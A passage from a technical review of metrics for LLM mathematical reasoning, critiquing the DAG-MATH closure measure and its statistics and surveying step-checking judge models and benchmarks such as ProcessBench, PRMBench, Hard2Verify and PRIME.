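The pattern also largely disappears on HMMT. Correct solutions from Gemini-2.5-Flash are slightly longer than its wrong ones (37.4 steps versus 36.6), and GPT-4.1-mini and Qwen3-30B show no difference. Only Gemini-2.5-Flash-Lite still has much longer wrong solutions. Zhang and colleagues observe that correct and wrong solutions look alike when accuracy is low. Low accuracy cannot be the whole explanation, because Gemini-2.5-Flash is about as accurate on HMMT as Gemini-2.5-Flash-Lite is on AIME, where the difference is large.

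The paper describes the perfect solutions as the densest and treats this as a sign of concentrated reasoning. But as with the reference graphs, the density formula gives higher values to smaller graphs. On AIME, perfect solutions have the fewest arrows per step for all five models. For Gemini-2.5-Flash, the figure is 1.32 for perfect solutions, 1.49 for correct ones and 1.50 for wrong ones.

The difference in size between correct and perfect solutions roughly grows with the gap between Pass@1 and PRR, though not as steadily as they report. On AIME, Qwen3-30B has a larger gap than Gemini-2.5-Flash-Lite (27.3 points against 21.5) but a smaller difference in size (4.2 steps against 5.4).

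### Does search inflate accuracy?

The word "inflate" suggests that some of the correct answers were undeserved. Lucky guessing can't explain much of Gemini-2.5-Flash's lead on AIME, because a random guess is right one time in a thousand. The model must have found most of the answers by methods that work better than chance, though not necessarily by valid reasoning. Closure can't show how many of the answers rested on valid reasoning.

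An unused step also doesn't always indicate search, since the model may only have omitted a citation, as in the heptagon solutions. Finding out how common this is would require reading a sample of the unclosed solutions and sorting the unused steps by cause, which the paper does only for examples.

The claim that the models have similar reasoning ability is also weakened because solving hard problems raises PRR only a little. Suppose that an easy problem takes 12 steps before the answer, a hard one takes 40, and every step has a 3.4% chance of going unused. A model that always solves the easy problem and never the hard one has a Pass@1 of 50% and a PRR of 33%. A model that always solves both has a Pass@1 of 100% and a PRR of 46%. The second model solves twice as many problems, but its PRR is only 1.4 times as high. If the five models mostly agree on the easy problems and differ on the hard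 ones, their PRRs will be closer together than their accuracies, even if some of them are much better at mathematics.

The most useful evidence on search comes from a smaller experiment on AIME, in which Zhang and colleagues turned on the thinking phase of the two Gemini models but still scored only the solution written for the user.

| Model | Thinking phase | Pass@1 | PRR | Closure rate among correct |
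|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini-2.5-Flash | off | 52.4% | 17.0% | 32% |
| Gemini-2.5-Flash | on | 64.0% | 35.9% | 56% |
| Gemini-2.5-Flash-Lite | off | 37.4% | 15.9% | 43% |
| Gemini-2.5-Flash-Lite | on | 49.2% | 24.5% | 50% |

With thinking, Gemini-2.5-Flash's PRR more than doubled. The main result seems to imply that the extra room to search raises accuracy without improving reasoning, but in that case Pass@1 should rise while PRR stays the same. Higher accuracy accounts for only a small part of the PRR increase, and the rest came from a higher closure rate. At the old closure rate, a Pass@1 of 64.0% would have given a PRR of about 21%. For Gemini-2.5-Flash-Lite, accuracy contributed rather more than closure did.

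A natural explanation is that the model now explored in the thinking phase and wrote up the result afterwards. If so, PRR would partly measure where a model searches. Turning on thinking changed Gemini-2.5-Flash's PRR by 19 points, while the highest and lowest of the five models in the main AIME comparison differ by only 5. Comparing the lengths of solutions written with and without thinking would help test the explanation, but the paper does not report those lengths.

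Zhang and colleagues emphasise that a substantial gap between Pass@1 and PRR remains even with thinking. For Gemini-2.5-Flash-Lite, the gap grew from 21.5 to 24.7 points. But the gap can grow simply because a model solves more problems. The closure rate, which adjusts for this, rose for both models.

### A prompt that asks for closure

Because the DAG-MATH prompt includes closure as a rule, PRR depends partly on how well a model follows instructions.

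To test the effect of the prompt, Zhang and colleagues put its bullet points into a table in one version and replaced the wording with synonyms in another. GPT-4.1's PRR on AIME was 16.8% with the original, 16.5% with the table and 15.8% with the synonyms. These small differences show that the phrasing of the closure rule matters little. How much the rule itself matters is still unclear, because both new versions kept it and the paper reports no run of the DAG-MATH format without it.

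There is indirect evidence that such an instruction can have an effect. Liu and colleagues measured how strongly the earlier text influences a model's predictions as it writes each step, and calculated what share of this influence went to steps with no path to the answer. When they told Qwen3-30B, the same version as in the closure experiment, to avoid digressions, repetition and alternative derivations, the share fell from 35.6% to 17.7% on MATH problems.

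The comparison exaggerates the effect because it includes only problems where the model's first solution contained steps that led nowhere. Across all its original solutions, the share was about 8%. A second attempt at the selected problems would probably have contained fewer such steps even without the instruction.

The same researchers also changed this habit by training. They fine-tuned a smaller model, Qwen3-4B, on its own correct solutions to MATH problems, once with the full text and once without the steps that did not lead to the answer. The trimmed solutions reduced the share from 16.8% to 10.0%, while Pass@1 was 78.2% in both cases. A developer could presumably raise a model's PRR in the same way without making it better at finding answers.

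The worked examples in the prompt matter too. In the main experiment, OpenAI's o4-mini had written the steps and parents of these examples, so the GPT models saw examples from their own family and the Gemini models did not. Zhang and colleagues repeated the AIME test for two models with examples from the same and from a different family:

| Model | Source of examples | Pass@1 | PRR |
|---|---|---|---|
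| GPT-4.1 | same family | 26.5% | 16.8% |
| GPT-4.1 | different family | 22.7% | 15.9% |
| Gemini-2.5-Flash | same family | 54.4% | 19.6% |
| Gemini-2.5-Flash | different family | 52.4% | 17.0% |

As the researchers point out, Gemini-2.5-Flash stays ahead of GPT-4.1 on both measures. However, the main comparison pairs the first row with the last, which makes the two PRRs look almost identical. When both models have examples from their own family, their PRRs differ by 2.8 points, which is still small but larger than the standard deviation of 2.1 points across the five models.

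### Who records the premises

PRR also depends on which model records the premises. Zhang and colleagues had two other models, Gemini-2.5-Flash with thinking and o4-mini, relist the parents of each step in GPT-4.1's AIME solutions. They did the same for a second set of solutions that GPT-4.1 had written in ordinary text, which they call natural chains of thought. Within each set, the solutions and answers are identical, and only the arrows between steps differ.

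| Solutions | Premises recorded by | PRR | Closure rate among correct | Area score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DAG-MATH | GPT-4.1 | 16.8% | 63% | 25.5% |
| DAG-MATH | Gemini-2.5-Flash | 14.7% | 55% | 25.3% |
| DAG-MATH | o4-mini | 11.4% | 43% | 24.9% |
| Natural | GPT-4.1 | 10.4% | 40% | 24.7% |
| Natural | Gemini-2.5-Flash | 7.8% | 30% | 24.1% |
| Natural | o4-mini | 4.7% | 18% | 23.8% |

The researchers conclude from the narrow range of the area scores that closure is an objective property that independent models can measure reliably. The PRRs in the same table are evidence against this, because replacing GPT-4.1 with o4-mini as the recorder lowers PRR by about a third for the DAG-MATH solutions and by more than half for the natural ones.

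The area score barely reflects this because it is Pass@1 multiplied by the average closed share of the correct solutions, and neither factor changes much here. For the DAG-MATH solutions, Pass@1 is 26.5% whoever records the premises, and dividing the area scores by it gives average closed shares of 96%, 95% and 94%. A correct solution has about 15 steps before the answer. If a recorder misses one link and this leaves a step unused, the solution's closed share drops from 100% to 93%, which hardly affects the area score, but the solution no longer counts toward PRR.

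The area score can also be used to estimate how far the unclosed solutions fall short. About 37% of GPT-4.1's correct DAG-MATH solutions are not closed, and they lower its average closed share by roughly 4 percentage points. These solutions therefore leave about a tenth of their steps unused on average, or one or two steps out of 15, so a single doubtful citation can easily determine whether such a solution counts as perfect reasoning.

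It is unclear which recorder is most accurate. The researchers inspected by hand a sample of ten solutions that were closed in GPT-4.1's record but not in the other models' records, and judged GPT-4.1's record better. This suggests that the other recorders missed some real links, but the sample was small and left out solutions that were closed in the other models' records but not in GPT-4.1's. The instructions also differed. GPT-4.1 listed the parents in its DAG-MATH solutions under the closure rule, while the prompts for recording premises afterwards did not include that rule. This may have widened the differences for the DAG-MATH solutions, but it cannot explain those for the natural solutions, where all three recorders worked without the rule.

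The choice of recorder also affects comparisons between models. With o4-mini as recorder, GPT-4.1's closure rate on AIME is 43%, about the same as the 43% that Gemini-2.5-Flash-Lite gets when it records its own premises. The other models' scores might fall just as far if o4-mini recorded their premises, but the paper reports those scores only for GPT-4.1. A fairer comparison would use one recorder for all five models, preferably one that did not write any of the solutions.

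The equivalence tests add less support than they appear to. Such tests check whether a difference is smaller than a margin chosen in advance, and Zhang and colleagues found the graphs from different recorders equivalent with a margin of 0.25. But the tests compared the graphs' size, their density, and the largest numbers of arrows into and out of a step. The number of steps cannot change when only the recorder does, and two graphs can have the same number of arrows but differ in which steps are used later.

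Natural solutions have lower PRRs because they are longer, which is a simpler explanation than the one the researchers propose. They argue that the DAG-MATH format improves logical coherence by making the model attend to dependencies. But the natural solutions averaged 40.3 steps, more than twice the length of the DAG-MATH solutions. If GPT-4.1's DAG-MATH solutions were as long as the natural ones, with the same chance of each step going unused, the earlier formula would predict a closure rate of about 30%. The actual rate for natural solutions is 40%. This comparison is approximate because the published lengths for natural solutions include those with wrong answers, but it gives no sign that steps in ordinary text are more likely to go unused.

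Recorders may have become more consistent since then. Liu and colleagues had three models from 2026, DeepSeek V4 Pro, GPT-6.1 Terra and Gemini 3.8 Flash, record the premises of the same MATH solutions. Pairs of recorders agreed with an F1 of 0.92 to 0.95, but the task was easier because the solver had divided each solution into a few major steps and stated a result for each. High agreement on arrows also does not guarantee agreement on closure. If two recorders each list 20 arrows and their F1 is 0.92, one or two of the arrows in each list are missing from the other, and a single arrow can be enough to change the verdict.

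### Uncertainty with 30 problems

To show that the gap between Pass@1 and PRR is not an accident of sampling, Zhang and colleagues increased the number of AIME solutions from 32 to 128 per problem for four of the models:

| Model | Pass@1 | PRR | Gap in points | Published 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini-2.5-Flash | 53.3% | 17.1% | 36.3 | 34.7 to 37.8 |
| Gemini-2.5-Flash-Lite | 38.5% | 15.5% | 22.9 | 21.6 to 24.3 |
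| GPT-4.1 | 25.1% | 16.1% | 9.0 | 8.2 to 10.0 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 30.3% | 20.4% | 9.9 | 9.0 to 10.9 |

They stress that every interval for the gap between Pass@1 and PRR excludes zero. This is a very weak test. The gap is the share of solutions that are correct but not closed, so it can never be negative, and a single such solution makes it positive. It is more interesting to know how precisely the experiment measures the size of the gap.

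The researchers calculated the intervals with the Wilson method, a standard formula for a proportion. For Gemini-2.5-Flash there are 30 × 128 = 3,840 solutions. If they were all independent, the standard error of a proportion of 0.363 would be

√(0.363 × 0.637 / 3,840) ≈ 0.0078,

or 0.78 percentage points. Multiplying by 1.96 gives a margin of 1.5 points either way, which matches the published interval. The calculation therefore treats 128 attempts at one problem as if they were attempts at 128 different problems.

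The interval is a reasonable guide to what would happen if Gemini-2.5-Flash wrote another 3,840 solutions to the same 30 problems. It is too narrow for predicting how the model would do on other problems of this kind, which is what most readers want to know. Solutions to the same problem tend to succeed or fail together, so the 128th solution to a problem adds much less information than the first.

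A standard approximation shows how much this can matter. With n solutions in total, m for each problem, and a correlation ρ between solutions to the same problem, the sample is worth about

n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

independent solutions. If ρ is 0.1, the 3,840 solutions are worth about 280, and the margin grows from 1.5 to nearly 6 points. If ρ is 0.4, they are worth about 74, and the margin is 11 points. In the extreme case where all the solutions to a problem have the same outcome, they are worth only 30. The paper does not report results by problem, so the correct value of ρ is unknown.

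*Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) recommends clustered standard errors for grouped data, which make this adjustment using the correlations in the data. Another option is to resample by problem:

1. Draw 30 problems at random from the original 30, allowing repeats.
2. Keep all 128 solutions to each problem drawn, and count them twice if the problem comes up twice.
3. Calculate the gap, or any other score, for this new sample.
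4. Repeat thousands of times, and take the range that contains the middle 95% of the results.

*Understanding Errors in LLM-Based Question Answering over Imperfect Tables* (2026) uses this procedure in another field, with 20,000 resamples over 29 base tasks. Two models should be compared on the same drawn problems, with the difference between their scores calculated in each resample. A hard problem lowers both models' scores, so the difference is usually more stable than either score.

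These methods still have limits with so few problems. *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems* (2026) warns that clustered standard errors and resampling both understate the uncertainty when there are few groups, though it mainly concerns benchmarks with 2 to 10 sources. The position paper *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) argues against the usual normal approximation for fewer than a few hundred data points. Adding problems from other years would help more than adding solutions to the same problems.

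The difference in closure rate between Gemini-2.5-Flash and GPT-4.1 is large and appears on all three contests, so it is unlikely to be an accident of the AIME problems. The evidence that the PRRs are similar is much weaker, because an experiment with 30 problems can easily fail to distinguish a true PRR of 16% from one of 21%. Failing to find a difference therefore does not show that the models are equally able.

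### Later models and other groups

As of December 2026, no other group appears to have published closure rates or PRRs, and none seem to exist for models released after 2025. *Giving Credit Where It's Due* uses a related idea in training, giving less credit to steps that contribute little to the answer. The share that Liu and colleagues measure is also related, but it weights steps by their influence on the model and does not show how many solutions are closed. In their data, it was not consistently related to whether the answer was correct.

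*CoTJudger* (Li, Shi and colleagues, 2026) is the broadest similar comparison, covering 21 reasoning models and 896 questions, 364 of them in mathematics. It measures how much of a response one could delete. The method links the steps in a graph, looks for the shortest route from the problem to a correct answer, and has GPT-5 check that the answer follows from the steps on that route alone. The redundancy ratio is the proportion of steps outside that route.

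| Model | Accuracy | Average steps | Steps on shortest route | Redundancy ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini-3-Pro | 70% | 10.7 | 7.0 | 0.33 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 82% | 21.5 | 9.1 | 0.34 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 78% | 21.8 | 11.9 | 0.37 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 83% | 149.8 | 12.4 | 0.78 |
| Qwen3-Max | 85% | 181.2 | 46.8 | 0.87 |

A response can close and still have a high redundancy ratio, because the ratio counts a sound check of the answer or a second proof as redundant, even if the final step cites both. Like closure, the ratio also depends heavily on length. For four of these five models, the shortest route has 7 to 13 steps, while the whole response has 11 to 150.

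The responses may also be different kinds of text. Gemini-3-Pro averaged 4,160 tokens (the word fragments that models read and write) but only 10.7 steps, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 averaged 451 tokens and 21.8 steps. Li and colleagues extracted the reasoning differently depending on the model's interface, and Gemini-3-Pro's token count probably includes thinking missing from its graph. A model that shows only a summary of its thinking will look more efficient than one that shows all of it, just as Gemini-2.5-Flash had a higher PRR when it could explore before writing its solution.

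## Checking each step with a judge model

Mathematicians can judge whether each step is valid, but they work slowly. Pandit, Xu and colleagues (2025) report in *Hard2Verify* that grading one olympiad solution step by step took 90 minutes on average, and reviewing it took another 63. Researchers with thousands of solutions to check usually use a judge model, a language model prompted to decide whether a solution, or a step in it, is correct. GPT-5, the best judge tested in *Hard2Verify*, rejected 94% of the flawed solutions but also about one in seven of the sound ones.

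### The procedure

The judge receives the problem, the solution split into numbered steps, and sometimes the correct answer or a full reference solution. Researchers prompt it either to find the first wrong step or to give a verdict on every step. In the first case, the judge returns the step's number, or −1 if it finds no error. Researchers often run the judge several times, commonly eight, and take the majority verdict.

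*ProcessBench* (Zheng, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) gives an example in which the problem asks for the integer n from 0 to 180 with cos n° = cos 568°. The solution correctly reduces 568° to 208°, but then applies the false rule cos θ = cos(180° − θ) and arrives at cos 28°, when the correct n is 152. The judge, QwQ-32B-Preview, found that the rule fails for θ = 30° and correctly identified the step that uses it as the error.

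Giving the judge model the correct answer helps in some settings and hurts in others. In *OPV*, Wu, Kong and colleagues (2025) tested how well R1-Distill-Qwen-32B located first errors, both with and without being given the correct answer. The answer raised the model's score from 71.1 to 76.3 out of 100 on one set of solutions, but lowered it from 73.6 to 60.8 on another. A researcher can test both versions of the prompt on a few dozen human-labelled solutions before choosing one.

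### Process reward models

Process reward models usually score each step from 0 to 1. Most write no critique, so they take little compute, but a reader can't see why a step got a low score.

The meaning of the score depends on the judge model's training labels. Some models are trained on human verdicts on steps, such as those in the public dataset from Lightman's group. Others are trained on automatic labels. To produce these, a language model completes the solution many times from a given step, and the step's label reflects how often the completions reach the correct answer. Math-Shepherd, from 2023, popularised this method.

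Automatic labels measure how likely a model is to reach the correct answer from a given step, which is different from whether the step is valid. If a solution cancels the sixes in 16/64, nearly every completion will end in the correct answer, 1/4, so the invalid step gets a high label. A valid step that starts a difficult method may get a low label. Zheng and colleagues add that the labels depend on which model writes the completions.

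The labels are also noisy. Xiong, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Can Language Models Learn to Reject Their Own Bad Reasoning Steps?*, followed one solution in which each step changed the chance of success by about five percentage points on average. If δ is the change and p the chance of success, detecting it with 80% power takes roughly

2p(1 − p)(1.96 + 0.84)² / δ²

completions before the step and as many after it. With p = 0.5 and δ = 0.05, this is about 1,600. Using 16 completions at each point, they could distinguish only 2.3% to 24.0% of the changes from noise, depending on the model and problems.

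Xiong and colleagues also used a process reward model to choose among eight solutions to contest problems. For Qwen3-14B, the chosen solutions had an average final-answer accuracy of 54.6%, compared with 54.5% for a single solution. Taking the most common of the eight answers gave 62.4%. This is little evidence of whether the scores find invalid steps, but it is a poor result for a model meant to recognise good reasoning.

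### From step scores to a verdict

There are several ways to turn step scores into a verdict on the whole solution. One can take the lowest score, multiply the scores together, or report the first step below a threshold. Some researchers take the mean. Here are three invented solutions:

| Step scores | Minimum | Product | Mean | First score below 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 steps at 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.74 | 0.99 | none |
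| 80 steps at 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.45 | 0.99 | none |
| 29 steps at 0.99 and step 12 at 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.15 | 0.96 | step 12 |

The mean hides a single bad step, even one that ruins the proof. The product is the right choice if each score is an accurate probability that the step is valid, given that all earlier steps are. Otherwise it penalises length, and with a threshold of 0.5 it would reject the 80-step solution. The minimum and the first-failure rule accept the same solutions if they use the same threshold, but the first-failure rule also identifies where the solution first fails.

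Xia and colleagues report that the minimum clearly beat both the arithmetic and geometric means at detecting invalid solutions. The table behind this claim seems to contain a copying error, because its figures for the minimum match their results for single steps. With the whole-solution figures from their main table, the minimum still beats the geometric mean for six of seven models, but only by 90.8 to 90.3 for the best model.

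The chance of a false alarm grows with the length of the solution. If a judge accepts 99% of valid steps and its errors are independent, it accepts every step of a valid 30-step solution with probability 0.99³⁰ ≈ 0.74. To accept 95% of such solutions, it would have to accept 99.83% of valid steps.

A judge model's errors on different steps are not independent. In Hard2Verify, GPT-5 accepted 94.35% of valid steps, and the solutions average 9.3 steps. If its errors were independent, it would accept 58% of sound solutions of that length, but it accepted 36 of 42, or 86%. The valid steps it rejected are probably concentrated in a few solutions. Many may also be in flawed solutions, where they don't affect the acceptance rate for sound ones.

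One way to reduce false alarms is to check each flagged step again. *Evaluating Research-Level Math Proofs via Strict Step-Level Verification* (2026) uses a second check that can overturn the judge's finding that a step is flawed. If such a check overturned half of the false alarms in the example, 86% of the sound solutions would pass instead of 74%. However, it could also clear steps that contain real errors.

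### Steps that are hard to judge

A model may make an error and correct it later in the same solution. If one line gives 7 × 8 as 54 and the next changes it to 56, a judge following a strict first-error rule rejects the solution. Wu and colleagues avoid this by having another model summarise the solution, leaving out abandoned attempts and withdrawn claims, before the judge checks the summary. In a training dataset filtered only by final answer, their judge estimated that 7.0% of the solutions were false positives, close to the experts' assessment. However, the summarising model may repair a faulty argument or omit the faulty line. Even when Zheng and colleagues asked a model only to insert paragraph breaks, it sometimes changed the text of the solution, though in under 0.5% of cases.

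Steps that build on an earlier error are also difficult to label. In the cosine example, the step after the false rule correctly states that cos(−28°) = cos 28°. Zheng and colleagues leave such steps unlabelled because people can reasonably disagree about them. Pandit and colleagues count every step that depends on an error as wrong. *Correct Prediction, Wrong Steps?* does the same in its judge prompt's example, where the conclusion "the answer is 120" is invalid because it follows from 0.15 × 80 = 120.

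Whether errors carry forward to later steps does not affect whether a solution passes, but it can greatly change the share of steps counted as valid. In the seven-step triangle solution that Guo and colleagues print, only steps 3 and 7 introduce errors. Five of the seven steps are valid if the judge assesses each deduction on its own terms, but only the first two are valid if errors carry forward.

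Judge models often accept true statements that a solution hasn't adequately justified. Pandit and colleagues describe an olympiad solution in which Gemini 2.5 Pro made a general claim about polynomials but proved it for only one input. The human annotators rejected the step, but the judge, Seed-OSS-36B, accepted it without mentioning the gap. The same judge accepted a proof by cases that left out a case.

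The judges' prompt may be partly responsible. It defined a correct step as one that has correct content and is "logically consistent with all previous steps". The human annotators' stricter instructions required every conclusion to be deducible from earlier correct steps. A true but unproved lemma is consistent with everything before it, so it could pass under the judges' prompt but fail under the annotators' instructions. *Evaluating Research-Level Math Proofs via Strict Step-Level Verification* counts a step as verified only after the judge has written out a derivation of it.

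A human grader or judge model given a reference solution may reject a correct but unfamiliar method. Pandit and colleagues warned their annotators that the official solution was only one valid approach. Their judge prompt included no reference solution, but a prompt that does should include the same warning.

### ProcessBench and PRMBench

To test a judge, researchers compare its verdicts with human labels. Most of the studies here use the following score, where TPR is the share of sound cases that the judge accepts and TNR is the share of flawed cases that it catches:

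F1 = 2 × TPR × TNR / (TPR + TNR).

A judge that accepts everything has a TPR of 100% and a TNR of 0%, so its F1 is 0. The usual F1 score in machine learning uses precision instead of TNR, so Pandit and colleagues call the version with TNR balanced F1.

ProcessBench has 3,400 solutions by 12 models to problems from GSM8K, MATH, OlympiadBench and Omni-MATH. The judge must identify the first error or find that there is none. Experts with doctoral-level training labelled each solution, and Zheng and colleagues kept a solution only if three of up to five experts agreed. This rule removed about 30% of the solutions, so the benchmark leaves out many of the cases that people find hardest.

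The experts found errors in 3.5% of the solutions with correct answers on GSM8K, 18.8% on MATH, 32.2% on OlympiadBench and 51.8% on Omni-MATH. Other human graders found the same rise with difficulty. The true rates may be higher, because experts agreed less readily on flawed solutions, so more of those were probably discarded.

These scores are averages over the four sets:

| Judge | Type | F1 |
|---|---|---|
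| Math-Shepherd | process reward model, automatic labels | 31.5 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B-PRM800K | process reward model, human labels | 56.5 |
| GPT-4o | prompted judge | 61.9 |
| QwQ-32B-Preview | prompted judge | 71.5 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B | process reward model, automatic and judge-model labels | 78.3 |
| o1-mini | prompted judge | 87.9 |

All of these scores date from December 2024, except the one for Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B, which came out in 2025. The reasoning models did well partly because they could work through a step before giving a verdict. Zheng and colleagues also found that scores on olympiad problems dropped more for the reward models available at the time than for the prompted judges.

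By December 2025, ProcessBench had become too easy as a test of whether models can tell if a solution contains an error. Most long-reasoning models that Wu and colleagues tested scored above 90 on this task. Finding the exact step was harder, and the best model in their comparison, gpt-oss-120b, scored 80.3. Wu and colleagues calculate F1 differently, so their scores aren't directly comparable with those in the table.

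ProcessBench is still a common test for new process reward models. In *Learning Process Rewards via Reasoning State Propagation* (2026), a new training method beat Qwen2.5-Math-PRM on the MATH problems, but the older model remained the strongest overall. *The Weakest Link Tells It All* (2026) uses ProcessBench to test step scores learned only from whether final answers were correct, an attractive approach because human labels are expensive.

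PRMBench tests judges on more kinds of fault. Song, Su and colleagues (2025), in *PRMBench*, took correct solutions from the Lightman group's dataset and had GPT-4o insert faults into most of them. The result is 6,216 cases with 83,456 step labels, in three groups:

- Simplicity covers redundant steps and circular reasoning.
- Soundness covers false statements, contradictions between steps, rules borrowed from a setting where they do not apply, and false claims made with great confidence.
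- Sensitivity covers missing conditions and subtly altered statements. It also includes correct alternative solutions, which the judge should accept.

The overall score is the F1 for detecting faulty steps, adjusted for judges that favour one verdict. Humans scored 83.8. The best model in early 2025, Gemini-2-Thinking, scored 68.8, and Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B scored 68.2.

The reward models did worst on redundant steps. Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B scored 78.6 on confident false claims but only 50.4 on redundant steps, where humans scored 80.2. Training a model to recognise correct steps does not teach it to mark down steps that are correct but useless. Redundancy is closer to what closure measures, so a model that judges validity well may still fail to judge whether a solution needs all its steps.

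Inserting faults makes it easy to test each type of fault separately, but they may not resemble the mistakes models make on their own. Some reward models were also trained on the dataset that supplied the original solutions. *GPRM* (2026), a paper from November on a new reward model, uses both PRMBench and ProcessBench.

### Judging frontier models' proofs

Hard2Verify uses natural errors by stronger models. GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 wrote solutions to 80 recent problems from ten olympiads and similar contests. Most of the problems require more than a short answer. After filtering, Pandit and colleagues had 200 solutions with 1,860 steps. Their 52 annotators spent over 500 hours labelling every step, with three rounds of review. They found that 1,080 steps were correct and that only 42 solutions were correct throughout.

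The researchers tested 29 judges and process reward models. All figures in this table are on a scale from 0 to 100, and the last three columns are F1 scores:

| Judge | Valid steps accepted | Invalid steps caught | Every step | Whole solution | First error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 94.4 | 78.7 | 85.8 | 89.5 | 69.7 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 88.2 | 78.6 | 83.1 | 85.5 | 52.5 |
| gpt-oss-120B | 94.5 | 61.7 | 74.6 | 83.7 | 60.6 |
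| Claude Sonnet 4 | 97.5 | 43.7 | 60.4 | 73.4 | 39.3 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B | 89.5 | 22.1 | 35.5 | 64.9 | 37.3 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 98.4 | 10.1 | 18.4 | 28.2 | 2.5 |

The weak judges failed by approving nearly everything. Llama-3.3-70B, which scored 58.0 on ProcessBench, located the first error in only 2 of 158 flawed solutions.

Judges are better at rejecting a flawed solution than at locating its first error, because a judge that flags the wrong step still correctly rejects the solution. The verdict on the whole solution is enough to measure how many correct answers rest on flawed reasoning. But a judge with GPT-5's error rates would overestimate the share of flawed solutions when flaws are rare. If 10% of a model's solutions were flawed, the judge would flag about 22% of all solutions, and more than half of the flagged ones would be sound.

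Asking the judge for a verdict on every step, then taking the first step it rejects as the first error, raised Gemini 2.5 Pro's first-error score from 52.5 to 62.8 and GPT-5's from 69.7 to 75.7, but lowered Seed-OSS-36B's from 45.2 to 33.6. Pandit and colleagues suggest that asking about every step makes the judge examine each one more closely, which helps only if the judge can make use of the closer look.

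With gpt-oss-20B at its lowest reasoning setting, a majority vote over as many as 16 runs did no better than a single run, while having the same model reason for longer raised its F1 on steps from 59.7 to 70.9. The researchers attribute the difference to proof checking being sequential. A simpler reason may also contribute, which is that voting helps with errors the judge usually catches but hurts with those it usually misses. For example, if a judge has a 40% chance of catching a certain error on each run, a majority of nine runs will catch it only 27% of the time.

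Researchers have since tried to make judges stricter. In *The Hidden Signal of Verifier Strictness* (2026), adjusting a judge's internal activations raised F1 on Hard2Verify 2.2 points above voting over eight runs, with about a seventh of the computation. *Pseudo-Formalization for Automatic Proof Verification* (2026) compares a method that rewrites the proof before checking it with a baseline of GPT-5.4-mini using the original step-by-step prompt. Most published scores on these benchmarks are still for models from 2025, so they probably understate what the best judges of late 2026 can do.

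### PRIME as a test of judges

PRIME, the university-level benchmark with many correct answers from flawed derivations, measures how often a judge's verdict matches the experts'. The prompt asks whether the derivation is sound and, separately, whether the final answer is correct. The judge approves a response only if both answers are yes. Wang and colleagues, who built the benchmark, report these accuracies in percent:

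| Judge | Final answer | Answer and derivation |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini-2.5-Pro, thinking | 91.5 | 88.6 |
| GPT-5, thinking | 90.2 | 88.1 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2, thinking | 91.4 | 87.0 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 90.0 | 81.6 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2, no thinking | 87.8 | 77.1 |
| CompassVerifier-32B | 88.7 | 73.3 |
| Math-Verify (rule-based) | 67.7 | 65.9 |

The paper's text calls GPT-OSS-120B the best open model, but several others score higher in the paper's table, including DeepSeek-V3.2 with thinking. GPT-OSS-120B was also at a disadvantage, because the benchmark contains only responses on which that model's repeated verdicts had differed.

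The best judge scores less than six points higher than would a program that checked every final answer perfectly and ignored the derivations. Such a program would score about 83%, because flawed derivations with correct answers make up 16.98% of PRIME. However, no judge in the test checks answers perfectly, so some of their mistakes are about the answer rather than the reasoning.

Thinking raised DeepSeek-V3.2's accuracy by under 4 points when it judged answers alone, but by almost 10 when it judged answers and derivations together. CompassVerifier-32B, which specializes in comparing answers, does well when it judges only the answer but much worse when it must also judge the derivation.

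### Judging human solutions

Judges that do well on text written by models can do much worse on human work. In *RealMath-Eval*, Mao, Xu and colleagues (2026) collected 224 exam solutions by high-school students, 16 for each of 14 problems. They also had language models write 224 solutions to the same problems in the style of students. Experts marked both sets with a points scheme, and four judge models received the same scheme and a reference solution.

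| Judge | Exact mark, students | Exact mark, models | Off by 2 or more points, students | Off by 2 or more points, models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.5 Plus | 37.9% | 57.8% | 26.3% | 17.4% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 37.7% | 67.6% | 28.7% | 12.8% |
| GPT-5.2 | 33.9% | 51.6% | 41.1% | 26.9% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 25.9% | 37.4% | 48.7% | 43.4% |

When a second person marked 50 of the student solutions, 82% of the marks matched exactly and none differed by two points or more, so vague marking rules do not explain the low agreement.

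Mao and colleagues examined the 64 student solutions on which Gemini 3 Pro's grade was off by at least two points. In 26, the judge mainly misjudged how severely to penalise an error, often giving credit for work that followed from a miscalculation. In 20, it was too lenient about gaps in the logic. In the other 18, it mishandled skipped steps or unusual layout.

The researchers argue that students make more varied errors than models do, and that their next steps are harder for a model to predict. Rewriting the surface style did not remove the difference. The students' work also went through handwriting recognition and correction, which may have added some difficulty. A judge's accuracy on one kind of text may therefore not carry over to another, such as solutions from a newer model.

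### ReasonEval's validity and redundancy scores

If p₊, p₀ and p₋ are ReasonEval's probabilities that a step is correct and useful, correct but not useful, or wrong, the step's validity is p₊ + p₀ and its redundancy is p₀. The whole solution gets the lowest validity and the highest redundancy, as in this invented example:

| Step | p₊ | p₀ | p₋ | Validity | Redundancy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.90 | 0.08 | 0.02 | 0.98 | 0.08 |
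| 2 | 0.20 | 0.70 | 0.10 | 0.90 | 0.70 |
| 3 | 0.35 | 0.05 | 0.60 | 0.40 | 0.05 |

The solution's validity is 0.40 because of step 3, and its redundancy is 0.70 because of step 2. Xia and colleagues use a validity threshold of 0.5 to detect invalid steps but 0.25 to estimate false positive rates, so this solution would fail the first and pass the second.

With the lower threshold, ReasonEval estimated false positive rates of 29.8% and 31.3% for two models from 2023, and human readers found 29.2% and 28.3%. The researchers chose the threshold using these human readings, so the match is weaker evidence than it seems.

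ReasonEval's redundancy also differs from a lack of closure. ReasonEval gives high redundancy scores to solutions that begin by restating the problem, whereas a dependency graph counts the restated facts as used if a later step cites them. Xia and colleagues found redundancy harder to detect than invalidity, and for the redundancy score, the mean did slightly better than the maximum.

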